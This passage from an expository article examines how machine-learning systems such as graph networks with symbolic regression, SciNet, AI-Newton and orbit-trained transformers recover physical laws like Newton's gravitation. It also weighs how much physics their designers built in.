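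| 100 numbers, penalty on their total size | 6 |
| 2 or 3 numbers, matching the dimensions of space | 8 |

The unrestricted network predicted accelerations almost as well as the one with the shortest messages. For the inverse-square force in two dimensions, both had a test error of 1.6. In three dimensions, the errors were 4.0 and 3.6. Good predictions therefore didn't show that a law could be extracted from the network. The most successful treatment built the number of components of a force into the network. The penalty on total size is more generic, because training finds that number, and it recovered the same laws except the two for electric charges.

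The researchers also helped with the second step by giving the symbolic regression program the distance r and the differences between the bodies' positions, already calculated. The edge function had worked from the positions themselves.

The 2019 paper's abstract says that the method recovered Newton's law of gravitation "without prior knowledge", but it also introduces the method as a way of imposing physically motivated inductive biases. The one formula the paper prints is for a force that falls off as 1/r in two dimensions, not for Newton's inverse-square law. The 2020 paper mentions the inductive biases in its title and narrows the claim, saying only that the method used no prior knowledge of the form of each force.

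### Thirty years of the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms, 31 bodies in all. They had positions and velocities for every half hour from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years, about the time Saturn takes to orbit the Sun, and kept the last three for checking.

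They replaced the node function with a plain division:

aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ F(mᵢ, mⱼ, rᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the acceleration of body i, and rᵢⱼ is the three-dimensional displacement between bodies i and j. F is a neural network that returns a three-dimensional force. For each pair of bodies, the program computes F once, then applies that force to one body and an equal and opposite force to the other, as Newton's third law requires. Training fits each mass mᵢ along with F, except the Sun's, which the researchers set to 1.

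Newton's third law makes it possible to work out the relative masses of the Sun and planets. If the forces two bodies exert on each other are equal and opposite, their accelerations are inversely proportional to their masses. Jupiter's acceleration towards the Sun is about 1,047 times the Sun's acceleration towards Jupiter, so the Sun must be about 1,047 times as massive as Jupiter.

The masses from this first step had an average error of 9.1 per cent across all bodies and ten training runs. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and small moons such as Nereid. Physics predicts this, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity and so can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies.

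For the second step, Lemos and colleagues gave PySR 500 examples of the trained network's inputs and the forces it returned. PySR tried over a hundred million formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It scored each of the best ones by how much the logarithm of the error fell compared with the next simpler formula, divided by the increase in complexity. In a list from the 2020 simulations, for an inverse-square force in two dimensions, replacing −184Δy/r² with −142m₂Δy/r³ cut the error from 914 to 160 and raised the complexity from 8 to 12. The logarithm of the error fell by 1.74, giving a score of 0.44, the highest in the list.

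For the solar system, the formula with the highest score was

F = −G m₁m₂ r⃗ / r³

where r⃗ is the displacement and r its length. Since r⃗/r³ has length 1/r², this is the inverse-square law. The researchers also used each leading formula to calculate three years of orbits, and this one came closest to the validation data. Both tests are open to somebody who doesn't know the law.

They then replaced the neural network F with the formula and fitted the masses again. The average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent, and the predicted orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The network's orbits had drifted noticeably within months. PySR's bias toward short formulas removed errors that the network had learned.

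### What the researchers built in

Lemos and colleagues are open about their assumptions. They write that the rediscovery "was only possible through the use of inductive biases", and name Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry in particular. Their design supplied the following:

- Each body has one fixed property that divides the total force on it to give its acceleration. This is Newton's second law, along with the concept of mass, which a later system, AI-Newton, was designed to define for itself.
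- The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite.
- Forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. A force that depended on three bodies at once would not fit the form.
- The force depends on the displacement between the bodies, not on their velocities or on where in space they are.
- No direction in space is special. The researchers encouraged this by rotating the data at random during training.
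- The data consist of positions and accelerations in three dimensions, for bodies that somebody has already identified.

The network had to learn the direction of the force, how the force varies with distance and the two masses, and the values of thirty masses. PySR also had to find the gravitational constant.

Two choices of representation made this easier. The network received the logarithms of the masses and of the distance, and returned in effect the logarithm of the force. Logarithms turn Newton's law, like Kepler's third law, into a weighted sum, which is about the simplest thing a neural network can learn:

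log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r

Lemos and colleagues mention the logarithms, which they used because distances and forces in the solar system vary so widely, as one of the choices that helped.

The other choice was to give PySR the distance r as a separate input. Because r is the square root of x² + y² + z² and PySR's four operations did not include a root, PySR could not have expressed the exact law without that input.

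People arguably supplied most of the physics. Newton published his laws of motion and the law of gravity in the same book, and the network started with the book's hardest concepts built in. It only had to find one function of two masses and a distance, in coordinates that turn power laws into straight lines.

But most of this structure is not specific to gravity, since much the same design recovered the laws for springs and electric charges in the 2020 simulations. It contains neither the mass of Jupiter nor the exponent 2 in the inverse-square law, whereas the units of G that AI Feynman received did contain that exponent. The assumptions still mattered, since a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits without these assumptions predicted well but did not yield Newton's law. The better reading of the result is therefore the more modest one, that the program worked out the law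 of gravity and the masses together when given Newtonian mechanics.

### How real the data were

Lemos and colleagues describe their result as a discovery from real observations and call the data noisy. The data came from Horizons, an online service of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). According to the manual, JPL's *Horizons System* (2022), the service interpolates the positions and velocities of planets and moons from orbits JPL calculated in advance, and usually reproduces those orbits to the millimetre.

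*The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431* (Folkner, Williams and colleagues, 2014) explains how JPL made one edition of these orbits. The positions "result from a numerically integrated dynamical model", which includes the gravity of the Sun, the planets, the Moon and 343 asteroids. JPL adjusted the model to fit measurements such as radio tracking of spacecraft and laser ranging to the Moon.

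The law of gravity was therefore already in the data, much as Kepler's ellipse was already in the Rudolphine tables that Khoo and colleagues gave to AI Feynman. This case is better in one important respect, because JPL's model matches modern measurements of the inner planets to within a kilometre, which it could not do if its law of gravity were badly wrong. But nobody has measured the positions of 31 bodies every half hour for 33 years. JPL used the theory to fill the gaps and remove the noise, and the network recovered masses that JPL had used in its calculations. The experiment shows that the method works on data with realistic masses and distances, but not that it would work on the measurements themselves.

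### Fewer assumptions

In *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides*, Zhong, Miller and Maggioni (2021) used JPL data with less physics built in. They took 500 years of daily positions and velocities for the Sun, the eight planets and the Moon. They assumed that each body's acceleration is a sum of pairwise terms along the lines joining the bodies, and that each term depends only on distance. Their learning procedure did not include mass and fitted a separate curve for each body's effect on every other body.

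The curves for the Sun's pull on the planets differed from Newton's law by about one part in 100,000, so the inverse-square law can be recovered from such data without building in mass or Newton's third law. But ten bodies need ninety curves, and a person has to notice that all ninety are the same function multiplied by different constants. This step makes the law universal, and Lemos and colleagues had built it in by using one function F for every pair.

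Flexible curves can also capture physics that a short formula misses. In the JPL data, the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round by about 577 arcseconds a century. Newton's law gives 533, and the difference was early evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity. The learned curves gave 567. Zhong and colleagues measured this over the 450 years they had trained on, and JPL's model includes Einstein's corrections, so the curves had fitted most of an effect that was in the training data.

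### New results from the method

The 2020 paper also reports a formula that nobody knew beforehand. It concerns dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues took 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and trained a graph network to predict how far the density of matter around each one exceeds the average. Symbolic regression then gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

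Here δᵢ is the excess density, M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the Cs are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists designed by hand. The architecture imposes the sum over neighbours.

The new formula is closer than it looks to the hand-designed one, which adds up the masses of all halos within 20 units of distance. In the new formula, the fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour counts almost fully up to a certain distance and hardly at all beyond it. The search thus found nearly the same cutoff, but with a radius fitted to the data, which may account for part of the improvement. The new formula also had seven constants to fit instead of three.

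In a more impressive second test, the researchers repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and got a formula of the same form. Its error on the halos they had left out was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network it came from.

In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues applied a related design to a laboratory experiment. They filmed between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, floating in an electrically charged gas. Separate neural networks learned the forces between pairs of spheres, the force from the surroundings and the drag of the gas. Together, the networks accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the spheres' accelerations in data kept back for testing.

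Yu and colleagues did not build in Newton's third law, because it fails for the effective forces between such particles. Ions stream downwards past each sphere and leave a wake beneath it, which affects a lower sphere differently from a higher one. For two almost identical spheres at different heights, the networks inferred a force on one that was about twice the force on the other at the shortest distance. For spheres at the same height, the inferred forces were equal and opposite, as theory predicts. The networks had therefore learned the third law from the data where it holds.

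The results also contradicted the common assumption that the charge of these particles grows as the cube root of their mass. The measured exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the pressure of the gas. Yu and colleagues fitted a standard formula for the force rather than extracting a new one, and the fit left systematic errors. If their model had had the third law built in, as the solar-system network did, it could not have represented the unequal forces.

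## Systems built to find their own variables and concepts

The solar-system network worked out the masses of thirty bodies, but its designers had built in the assumption that every body has a mass. BACON's critics complained that people had preprocessed its data, and the same complaint applies to any later system that starts from columns of angles or distances. Since 2018, several groups have tried to automate the choice of variables and concepts as well. SciNet compresses observations into a few numbers that nobody has defined beforehand. A system from Columbia University counts and extracts variables from video. AI-Newton writes definitions of new concepts in a formal language.

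### SciNet and the angles round the Sun

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, modelled SciNet on a physicist who watches an experiment, writes a short summary and later answers questions from the summary alone. One neural network, the encoder, turns the observations into a few numbers. A second, the decoder, uses these numbers to answer a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a certain time. The decoder never receives the observations themselves, so any information it gets about them must pass through the narrow layer between the two networks, whose units are called latent neurons. After training, the researchers examine what each latent neuron stores.

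Their best-known example concerns Mars:

1. The encoder receives two angles, the directions of the Sun and of Mars as seen from the Earth on some starting date, measured against the fixed stars.
2. It turns them into two numbers.
3. For each week that passes, the network adds a fixed amount to each number. Training sets the two amounts.
4. The decoder turns the updated numbers into the directions of the Sun and Mars for that week.

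The predictions had an average error of less than 0.4 per cent of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees. Iten and colleagues plotted the two latent numbers and found that each was a weighted sum of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. In the abstract, they compare this to "Copernicus' conclusion that the solar system is heliocentric".

The third step accounts for much of the result. The data came from a simulation in which both planets move on circles at constant speed. Seen from the Sun, the Earth therefore advances by about 6.9 degrees every week and Mars by about 3.7. Seen from the Earth, Mars advances by nearly 5 degrees a week when it is on the far side of the Sun and moves backwards by about 2.5 degrees a week when it is closest. A rule that can only add a constant fits the angles seen from the Sun but not those seen from the Earth. Iten and colleagues say that the network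 uses heliocentric angles "when forced" to find variables that change in a very simple way. They add in a note that other systems may have no such variables, in which case someone would have to try more complicated rules one after another.

The choice of inputs also helped the network. The Sun's direction from the Earth differs by 180 degrees from the Earth's direction from the Sun, so the data already contained one of the two heliocentric angles. The network had to work out only the other, that of Mars. It could do so from a single date because the orbit of Mars encloses the Earth's, and a line of sight from inside a circle crosses the circle once. If the researchers had picked Venus, whose orbit lies inside the Earth's, most lines of sight to the planet would have crossed its orbit twice, and the two input angles would have left its position ambiguous.

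It is also doubtful that the latent numbers favour Copernicus. Write R_E and R_M for the radii of the two orbits. The arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum of two arrows:

- one of length R_M, pointing in the direction of Mars from the Sun
- one of length R_E, pointing in the direction of the Sun from the Earth

In Copernicus's system, the two arrows describe Earth and Mars circling the Sun. In a simplified version of Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, the first arrow carries the centre of a small circle round the Earth, and the second carries Mars round that circle. Both systems use the same two steadily growing angles and make the same predictions. SciNet found that two such angles are enough to explain the backward loops of Mars, but it did not determine which body is at the centre.

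In the simulation, the direction of Mars from the Sun is the same as an angle that increases at a steady rate. For the real orbit, which is an ellipse, the two would differ by up to 10.7 degrees. A network that can only add constants would then do best to store the steady angle, a mathematical convenience, and leave the decoder to calculate the actual direction from the Sun.

*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) in effect ablates the third step. It kept the same physical set-up but let a network learn each latent number's rate of change as a function of the current values. The latent numbers were again weighted sums of the heliocentric angles, and the learned rates were two constants. This is better evidence than the original experiment, because the system could have kept the Earth-based angles, which would have sufficed since this week's pair determines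 next week's. The training probably favoured constant rates because a constant is the easiest function to learn. But such a simple solution existed only because the orbits were still circles and the inputs were still angles.

### How many numbers, and which ones

For Mars, the designers set the number of latent neurons to two. In another example, they used the data to determine the number. They trained SciNet repeatedly on simulated measurements of qubits, the two-state systems used in quantum computing, with more latent neurons each time. The prediction error stopped falling at two neurons for one qubit and six for a pair, which is also how many numbers quantum theory needs to describe each system.

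Iten and colleagues prove that the number of latent variables has a definite meaning if the decoder is smooth. If the answers depend on n independent features of the observations, a smooth decoder needs at least n latent variables. Without smoothness, one would always be enough, because it could store several values in alternate digits, as 0.1324 can store both 0.12 and 0.34. So even counting variables requires an inductive bias, in this case smoothness, though it is a very general one.

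The variables SciNet stores depend partly on how its designers sampled the training data. Given the positions of a damped pendulum over time, the network stored the strength of the restoring force in one latent neuron, the damping in another, and almost nothing in a third. The training rewarded latent numbers that vary independently, and the designers had varied these two quantities independently in their simulations. If they had instead varied the sum and the difference of the two independently, the same reward would have favoured the sum and the difference. The paper's conclusion says that SciNet recovers textbook variables "under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling".

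The abstract's claim that the method makes no prior assumptions about the system is therefore too strong. Iten and colleagues themselves write that what counts as a good representation is "a choice we have to make".

### Counting variables in a video

SciNet received angles and positions that someone had already measured. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from video and tried to find a system's state variables, the smallest set of numbers that describes its condition at any moment. A single pendulum needs two, its angle and angular velocity, and a double pendulum needs four.

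Their method has two stages. In the first, a network receives two consecutive frames and predicts the next two by way of a fairly long list of numbers. An algorithm then treats each list as a point and estimates how many dimensions the points occupy from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a typical point. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. In the second stage, another network compresses each list to the estimated number of dimensions, and the resulting numbers are the variables.

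The estimate was 2.05 for a simulated single pendulum and 4.71 for a filmed double pendulum. At 4.71, doubling the distance from a data point takes in about 26 times as many neighbours, whereas four variables should give 16. Hod Lipson, whose laboratory did most of the work, had earlier built Eureqa with Schmidt. He told Columbia Engineering (2022) that the team "thought this answer was close enough".

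Rounding the double pendulum's estimate of 4.71 to four variables required some physics. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* explains in a caption that the researchers rounded to the nearest even number because each position comes with a velocity. Ordinary rounding would have given five. It would also have given five for a "swing stick" sculpture (four variables, estimated at 4.89) and for a double pendulum with a spring as one arm (six variables, estimated at 5.34).

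Zhang, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later reran the method with Goldfeder and Lipson and compared it with a new one, TIDE. Their paper, *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (2024), reports quite different estimates for some systems. In the table, the original figures for the last three systems are whole numbers from Columbia Engineering's account.

| System | True number | Original | Rerun | TIDE |
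|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Double pendulum with spring | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Fire | unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

Estimates of the number of variables disagree most for systems where the correct number is unknown. The choice of algorithm also has a large effect. Chen and colleagues tried five algorithms and got estimates from 3.33 to 5.00 for the same double-pendulum data, and from 2.19 to 6.33 for a dot moving in a circle, which has two variables. They preferred the algorithm that did best across the six systems with known answers. That is a sensible way to choose, but an algorithm that works on pendulums may not work on a system as different as a fire.

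The researchers also prepared the video. A single frame shows where a pendulum is but not how fast it is moving, so they supplied frames in pairs. They cut the end of each double-pendulum recording, when the pendulum had lost energy and become easier to predict. They also rewired the air dancer, a small fabric figure above a fan, to run at 6.7 volts, because at 9 volts it often stood upright. Still, this gave the system far less help than a table of angles and angular velocities would have. The researchers did not specify that the double pendulum had two rigid arms, yet the system's estimate of the number of variables was roughly right.

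### Why the variables were hard to interpret

The researchers then tried to identify the four double-pendulum variables. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, kinetic and potential energies and various combinations, but, as Boyuan Chen told Columbia Engineering, "nothing seemed to match perfectly". Each time they restarted the program, it returned the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different.

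This is because the training requires only that the numbers be enough to reconstruct the frames. If an angle θ and an angular velocity ω are enough, so are θ + ω and θ − ω, or θ³ and ω + θ², or any of the infinitely many other pairs from which one can calculate θ and ω. Zhang and colleagues give the kinetic and potential energies of a pendulum as another familiar alternative, though these don't specify which side the pendulum is on or which way it is swinging.

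Many of the possible pairs of variables are also badly behaved. In the rerun, the variables jumped abruptly from one frame to the next, although the pendulum moved smoothly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) likewise reported a "highly disorganized state space" in such a system trained without further constraints.

TIDE adds those constraints. It penalizes variables for changing quickly from frame to frame, for changes in the rate of change, and so on up to the fourth order, and it trains a small network at the same time to predict how the variables will change. For the single pendulum, this lowered the measure of roughness from 178 to 1.1. The researchers then used PySR to express each new variable in terms of the known angle and angular velocity. The average squared error of these formulas was 0.006, compared with 0.34 for the original method. The first variable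 was approximately

z₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

The formula for z₀ contains the pendulum's angle θ but not its angular velocity ω, so TIDE had separated position from speed. But z₀ is not itself an angle, and no physicist would choose it as a variable. PySR could find the formula only because the researchers already had θ. For systems with known answers, they also set the number of variables to the true value rather than the estimate.

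Zhang and colleagues say that TIDE doesn't rely on prior physical knowledge. This is fair in that smoothness is not specific to pendulums, but they chose the constraints by asking what the variables people use have in common. Smoothness also doesn't always favour those variables. The angle of a pendulum that swings over the top jumps from 360 degrees to 0, and no single number can label every point of a circle without such a jump. Floryan (2021), in *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, avoids this problem by covering the set of states with overlapping patches, each with its own variables, much as the maps in an atlas cover the globe.

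### AI-Newton's language and experiments

A system that writes definitions avoids part of this problem, because people can read the definitions. One such system is AI-Newton, which a group led by Peking University physicist Yan-Qing Ma released in 2025. The group claimed that it derives physical laws from raw data without supervision or prior physical knowledge. Peking University's *PKU Research Team Makes AI System that Autonomously Detects Scientific Laws* (2025) calls it capable of "autonomously discovering fundamental physics laws from experimental data".

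One of the two parts of AI-Newton's knowledge base is a catalogue of 46 experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes. Depending on the experiment, the balls move freely, collide, oscillate on springs, fall, slide down a slope or orbit each other like planets. For each experiment, the system receives a list of the objects, their geometrical arrangement, the experimental settings, and the objects' positions at different times. The designers generated all the data by solving the equations of Newtonian mechanics and adding random errors.

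The other part is the theory, which *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) describes as three layers: symbols, concepts and laws. AI-Newton writes these in a domain-specific language, a small programming language for a single subject. In English, two typical definitions would read:

- For every ball, velocity is the derivative of position with respect to time.
- For every ball, mass is the amount by which a standard spring stretches when the ball hangs from it.

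The second definition works because the stretch is proportional to the ball's weight. In a simulation that follows Newton's laws, weight is proportional to the ball's resistance to acceleration, which is the mass in the second law.

In each cycle of the search, the system picks an experiment and a few concepts, favoring those that have proved useful and those it has seldom tried. It uses symbolic regression to look for a relation that holds in that experiment, then checks the relation in other experiments. If the relation fails there, the system looks for an extra term that would fix it. Useful expressions become new concepts, available in the next cycle.

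Energy conservation is one law that the system can build up in this way. In elastic collisions, the total of mv² over all the balls is the same before and after. For a ball on a spring, mv² alone is not constant. If a ball of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness k = 4 is released from a stretch of x = 1, mv² rises from 0 to 4 by the time the ball passes the middle, where its speed is 2. Meanwhile kx² falls from 4 to 0, so the sum mv² + kx², which is twice the energy, stays constant. Falling balls require another term, 2mgh, where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Orbiting bodies require −2Gm₁m₂/r. The finished law contains all of these terms, each with a switch that turns it on only in the experiments where it applies.

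Newton's second law has the same structure. For each ball and each direction, mass times acceleration plus the rate at which each potential energy changes with position is zero, again with switches. The two laws are also closely related mathematically. In one dimension, if V is the total potential energy, differentiating ½mv² + V with respect to time gives v(ma + dV/dx), where a is the acceleration and the expression in brackets is the one the second law sets to zero. The law of gravitation comes from the last of the energy terms, −Gm₁m₂/r, whose rate of change with distance is Gm₁m₂/r², the inverse-square force.

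The runs ended with about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. The language and the experiments had already supplied the following:

- Objects. The system never has to find a ball in a picture, or decide that the ball in one frame is the same as the ball in the next. The phrase "for every ball" also builds in the idea that laws hold for whole classes of things.
- Position and time, as numbers in a fixed frame of reference, and the lengths of springs.
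- Differentiation. Velocity is one step away from position, and acceleration is two.
- Fixed properties. The language has a special form for a number that belongs to an object and not to its motion, much like the intrinsic properties that BACON assigned to mercury and alcohol.
- The isolation of effects. The catalogue has three kinds of force, namely springs, gravity near the ground and gravity between bodies, and it includes experiments in which only one of them acts.

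Most of this is generic. Neither the language nor the list of inputs contains mass, energy, force or an inverse square, so AI-Newton started with considerably less mechanics than the solar-system network did. Its claim about prior knowledge would be roughly true if it were limited to forces and energy.

The choice of experiments is the most specific help the system receives. The three potential-energy terms correspond one to one to the three kinds of force in the catalogue. When a law fails in an experiment with one new effect, the system has to find only one missing term. With 1,000 candidate terms, finding one takes at most 1,000 trials, but finding three at once could take about 166 million, the number of ways to choose three terms from 1,000. Real experiments usually mix several effects, including friction, and much of the skill in early mechanics lay in separating them. An informative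 ablation would keep only the mixed experiments.

The group has since moved on to broader projects. *AI Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Jian, 2026), a talk by one of AI-Newton's designers, presents the system alongside Aether, an "integrated vibe research platform". According to *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics*, the team also plans to apply AI-Newton to quantum theory. This would be a harder test of the system's language, which begins with the positions of objects, because in standard quantum theory a particle doesn't have a definite position at each moment. Someone would have to supply different foundations for the language.

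### Many equivalent choices

The data can't determine which variables any of the three systems should choose, because if one set describes a physical system completely, so does any other set from which the first can be calculated. People have therefore recognized success by comparing the results with variables they already had. Iten and colleagues plotted SciNet's latent numbers against the heliocentric angles. Chen and colleagues tried to match theirs to angles, velocities and energies, much as researchers use linear probes to look for known quantities inside transformers. AI-Newton's definitions are easier to read, but only someone who knows mechanics could pick out energy from among 90 concepts.

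This check isn't possible for a new phenomenon. Nobody has a list of a fire's true variables, for example, to compare with the program's 24. Lipson suggested to Columbia Engineering that some phenomena may seem complex only because "we are trying to understand them using the wrong set of variables". Even if he is right, a set of variables that nobody can interpret does not yet help anyone understand those phenomena.

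Long-range prediction is one test that does not depend on human variables. When a network repeatedly takes its own predictions as inputs, small errors can build up until the predicted frames no longer resemble a pendulum. Chen and colleagues show that, under two assumptions, this cannot happen if the predictions pass through exactly as many numbers as the system has state variables, because there is no spare dimension for the errors to grow in. The test can show whether there are too many variables, but it cannot distinguish between equivalent sets of them.

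A stricter test is whether the same variable is useful elsewhere. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026) argues that new concepts will not come "from a single passive fit", because a concept usually emerges when the same mathematical structure appears in several situations. If the spring were the only experiment, for example, the stretch, its square and its logarithm would be equally good measures of a ball's mass. But two balls hung together stretch the spring by the sum of their separate amounts, and in a collision the total of mass times velocity stays the same. Both rules are simpler when mass is measured by the stretch than by its square. AI-Newton takes advantage of this by carrying concepts from one experiment to the next. This reduces the number of reasonable choices but still leaves the need for a preference, since a physicist who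 used squared masses could write every law correctly with square roots.

### What human scientists inherit

One defense of these systems is that no scientist starts from nothing either. Newton took the idea of inertia from Galileo and Descartes, and the planets' orbits from Kepler. Joseph Black had thermometers when he worked on specific heat. Iten and colleagues remark at the start of their paper that our theories may not be the simplest ones that fit the data, but those that followed most naturally from earlier theories. Floryan says that "convenience and intuition" drive the choice of state variables. By this standard, a machine that receives positions and times and comes up with mass and energy has made a real contribution, as a student would have.

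The defence is a good answer to the demand that a machine begin with no concepts at all, but it does not justify the phrase "without prior physical knowledge", because inherited knowledge is prior knowledge. Scientists have also revised what they inherited, as when Kepler gave up circular orbits and Black separated heat from temperature. AI-Newton can add a concept to its theory, but it has no way to reject "ball" or "position" as a starting concept, and SciNet could not replace the rule that its angles grow steadily. Xia and Zhang, whose program works from masses, distances and periods, concede that deeper concepts such as the nature of interactions remain beyond the scope of symbolic regression. They add that automating the creation of such concepts may be more important than finding particular equations.

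A fairer comparison would measure what a system adds to what its designers supplied, and ablation could do this for individual concepts. For example, one could remove every experiment in which a ball hangs from a spring. Mass could still be inferred from collisions between two balls, because the ball whose velocity changes half as much has twice the mass. If AI-Newton then defined mass from collisions and went on to find the second law, the concept would depend less on the spring experiment its designers had put in the catalogue.

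## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

AI-Newton began with balls, positions and a rule for differentiation. Many AI researchers hope that very large, general-purpose networks will need no such help. The main candidate is the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It learns to predict the next item, or token, in a sequence, and its attention mechanism lets it use any earlier token to do so. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data, often in this way, and then adapted to other tasks. These researchers hope that becoming good enough at prediction will require a network to build a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data.

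Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that could predict planetary orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned Newton's mechanics. Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would be, but Newton's mechanics also explained the ellipses and applied to problems unrelated to planets.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. Each sequence lists the planets' positions in a plane at intervals of a week or six months, and its first token gives the interval. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun), a range they divided into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. Their 109-million-parameter network treats the bins like words in a vocabulary and predicts which one comes next. It trained on 20 billion tokens.

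On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. A high score is easy to reach here because most planets don't move far between observations. Judging by the errors in the paper, a program that simply repeated each planet's last position would score about 0.998. But the transformer also did well 100 steps ahead, where its average squared error was about a thousandth of that program's.

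### The inductive bias probe

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues examined its inductive bias. A network that had absorbed Newtonian mechanics should favour functions of the Newtonian state, which for one planet and its star consists of their relative position, their relative velocity and the two masses. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has five steps:

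1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, in this case a random weighted sum of its components.
2. Calculate it for one point in each of 100 sequences, and fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these 100 examples. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a new task, usually with all the parameters free to change.
3. Do the same for 99 more invented quantities, starting each time from the original transformer.
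4. Have all 100 copies make predictions for the same set of new sequences.
5. Compare these predictions for many pairs of sequences. If two sequences are in nearly the same state, the copies should give them nearly the same value, whatever the invented quantity was. An oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, provides the standard.

The probe measures whether the network's guesses depend on the right things. It doesn't measure accuracy, because 100 examples can be extended in many ways and more than one may be compatible with Newton's laws. The transformer's guesses mostly didn't depend on the right things, since it made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

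### Five laws of gravity

The researchers then tried a quantity that physicists care about. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The predicted forces were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems with one planet each, and gave its predictions to PySR along with the distance r and the masses m₁ and m₂. If the predictions followed Newton's law, PySR should have returned m₁m₂/r². It returned a different formula for each of five samples, which the researchers call galaxies:

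| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, it never exceeds 0.001 in these data, so the second formula is nearly constant at 0.54. For comparison, the researchers built an oracle that estimates each force from the two labelled points with the most similar true states. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Commercial language models also did badly in a smaller version of the test. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

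The table is good evidence that the network's predictions followed no simple law, but not that the network had five different laws. Vafa and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples were random selections from the same test systems, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. When no short formula fits a set of numbers, a symbolic search will fit chance features of the sample and return a different formula each time.

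### Could any learner have inferred the masses?

The planet's mass appears in Newton's law of gravity but cancels out of the planet's own acceleration, as with Mercury and Venus in the solar-system network. A learner can therefore infer the mass only from the planet's pull on other bodies. Vafa and colleagues left out the pulls between planets because those pulls are small, and they treated the star's own movement as negligible.

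The sequences therefore contain practically no information about the planets' masses. These masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000, so the forces on two planets in the same orbit could differ by the same factor. Even someone who knew Newton's laws could not predict the strength of the force from such data. The star's mass can be inferred, because it affects the speed of the orbit. By Kepler's third law, it equals a³/T² in units of the Sun's mass, where a is the average distance in AU and T is the period in years.

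The researchers partly made up for the missing information by adding two labelled points from every test system to the fine-tuning data. Within one system only r changes, so the force times r² is constant, and a single label is enough to determine it. But the transformer would have had to memorize a separate constant for each of a thousand systems, whereas the oracle received the masses as inputs. The oracle's success shows that PySR can find the law from good predictions, but not that the orbits contained enough information to make them.

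The missing masses don't fully explain the transformer's poor results, though. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. This removed the planet's mass, leaving a force that depended only on the planet's position relative to the Sun. The transformer still did badly. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, recording positions from the pair's common centre of mass. Both masses can be worked out from these orbits, because the bodies' distances from the centre are inversely proportional to their masses and the period gives the total mass. The results were nearly the same, and PySR's formula was m₁/eʳ. This control appears only in an appendix, but it is better evidence against the transformer than the table of five laws.

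### Othello and the next legal move

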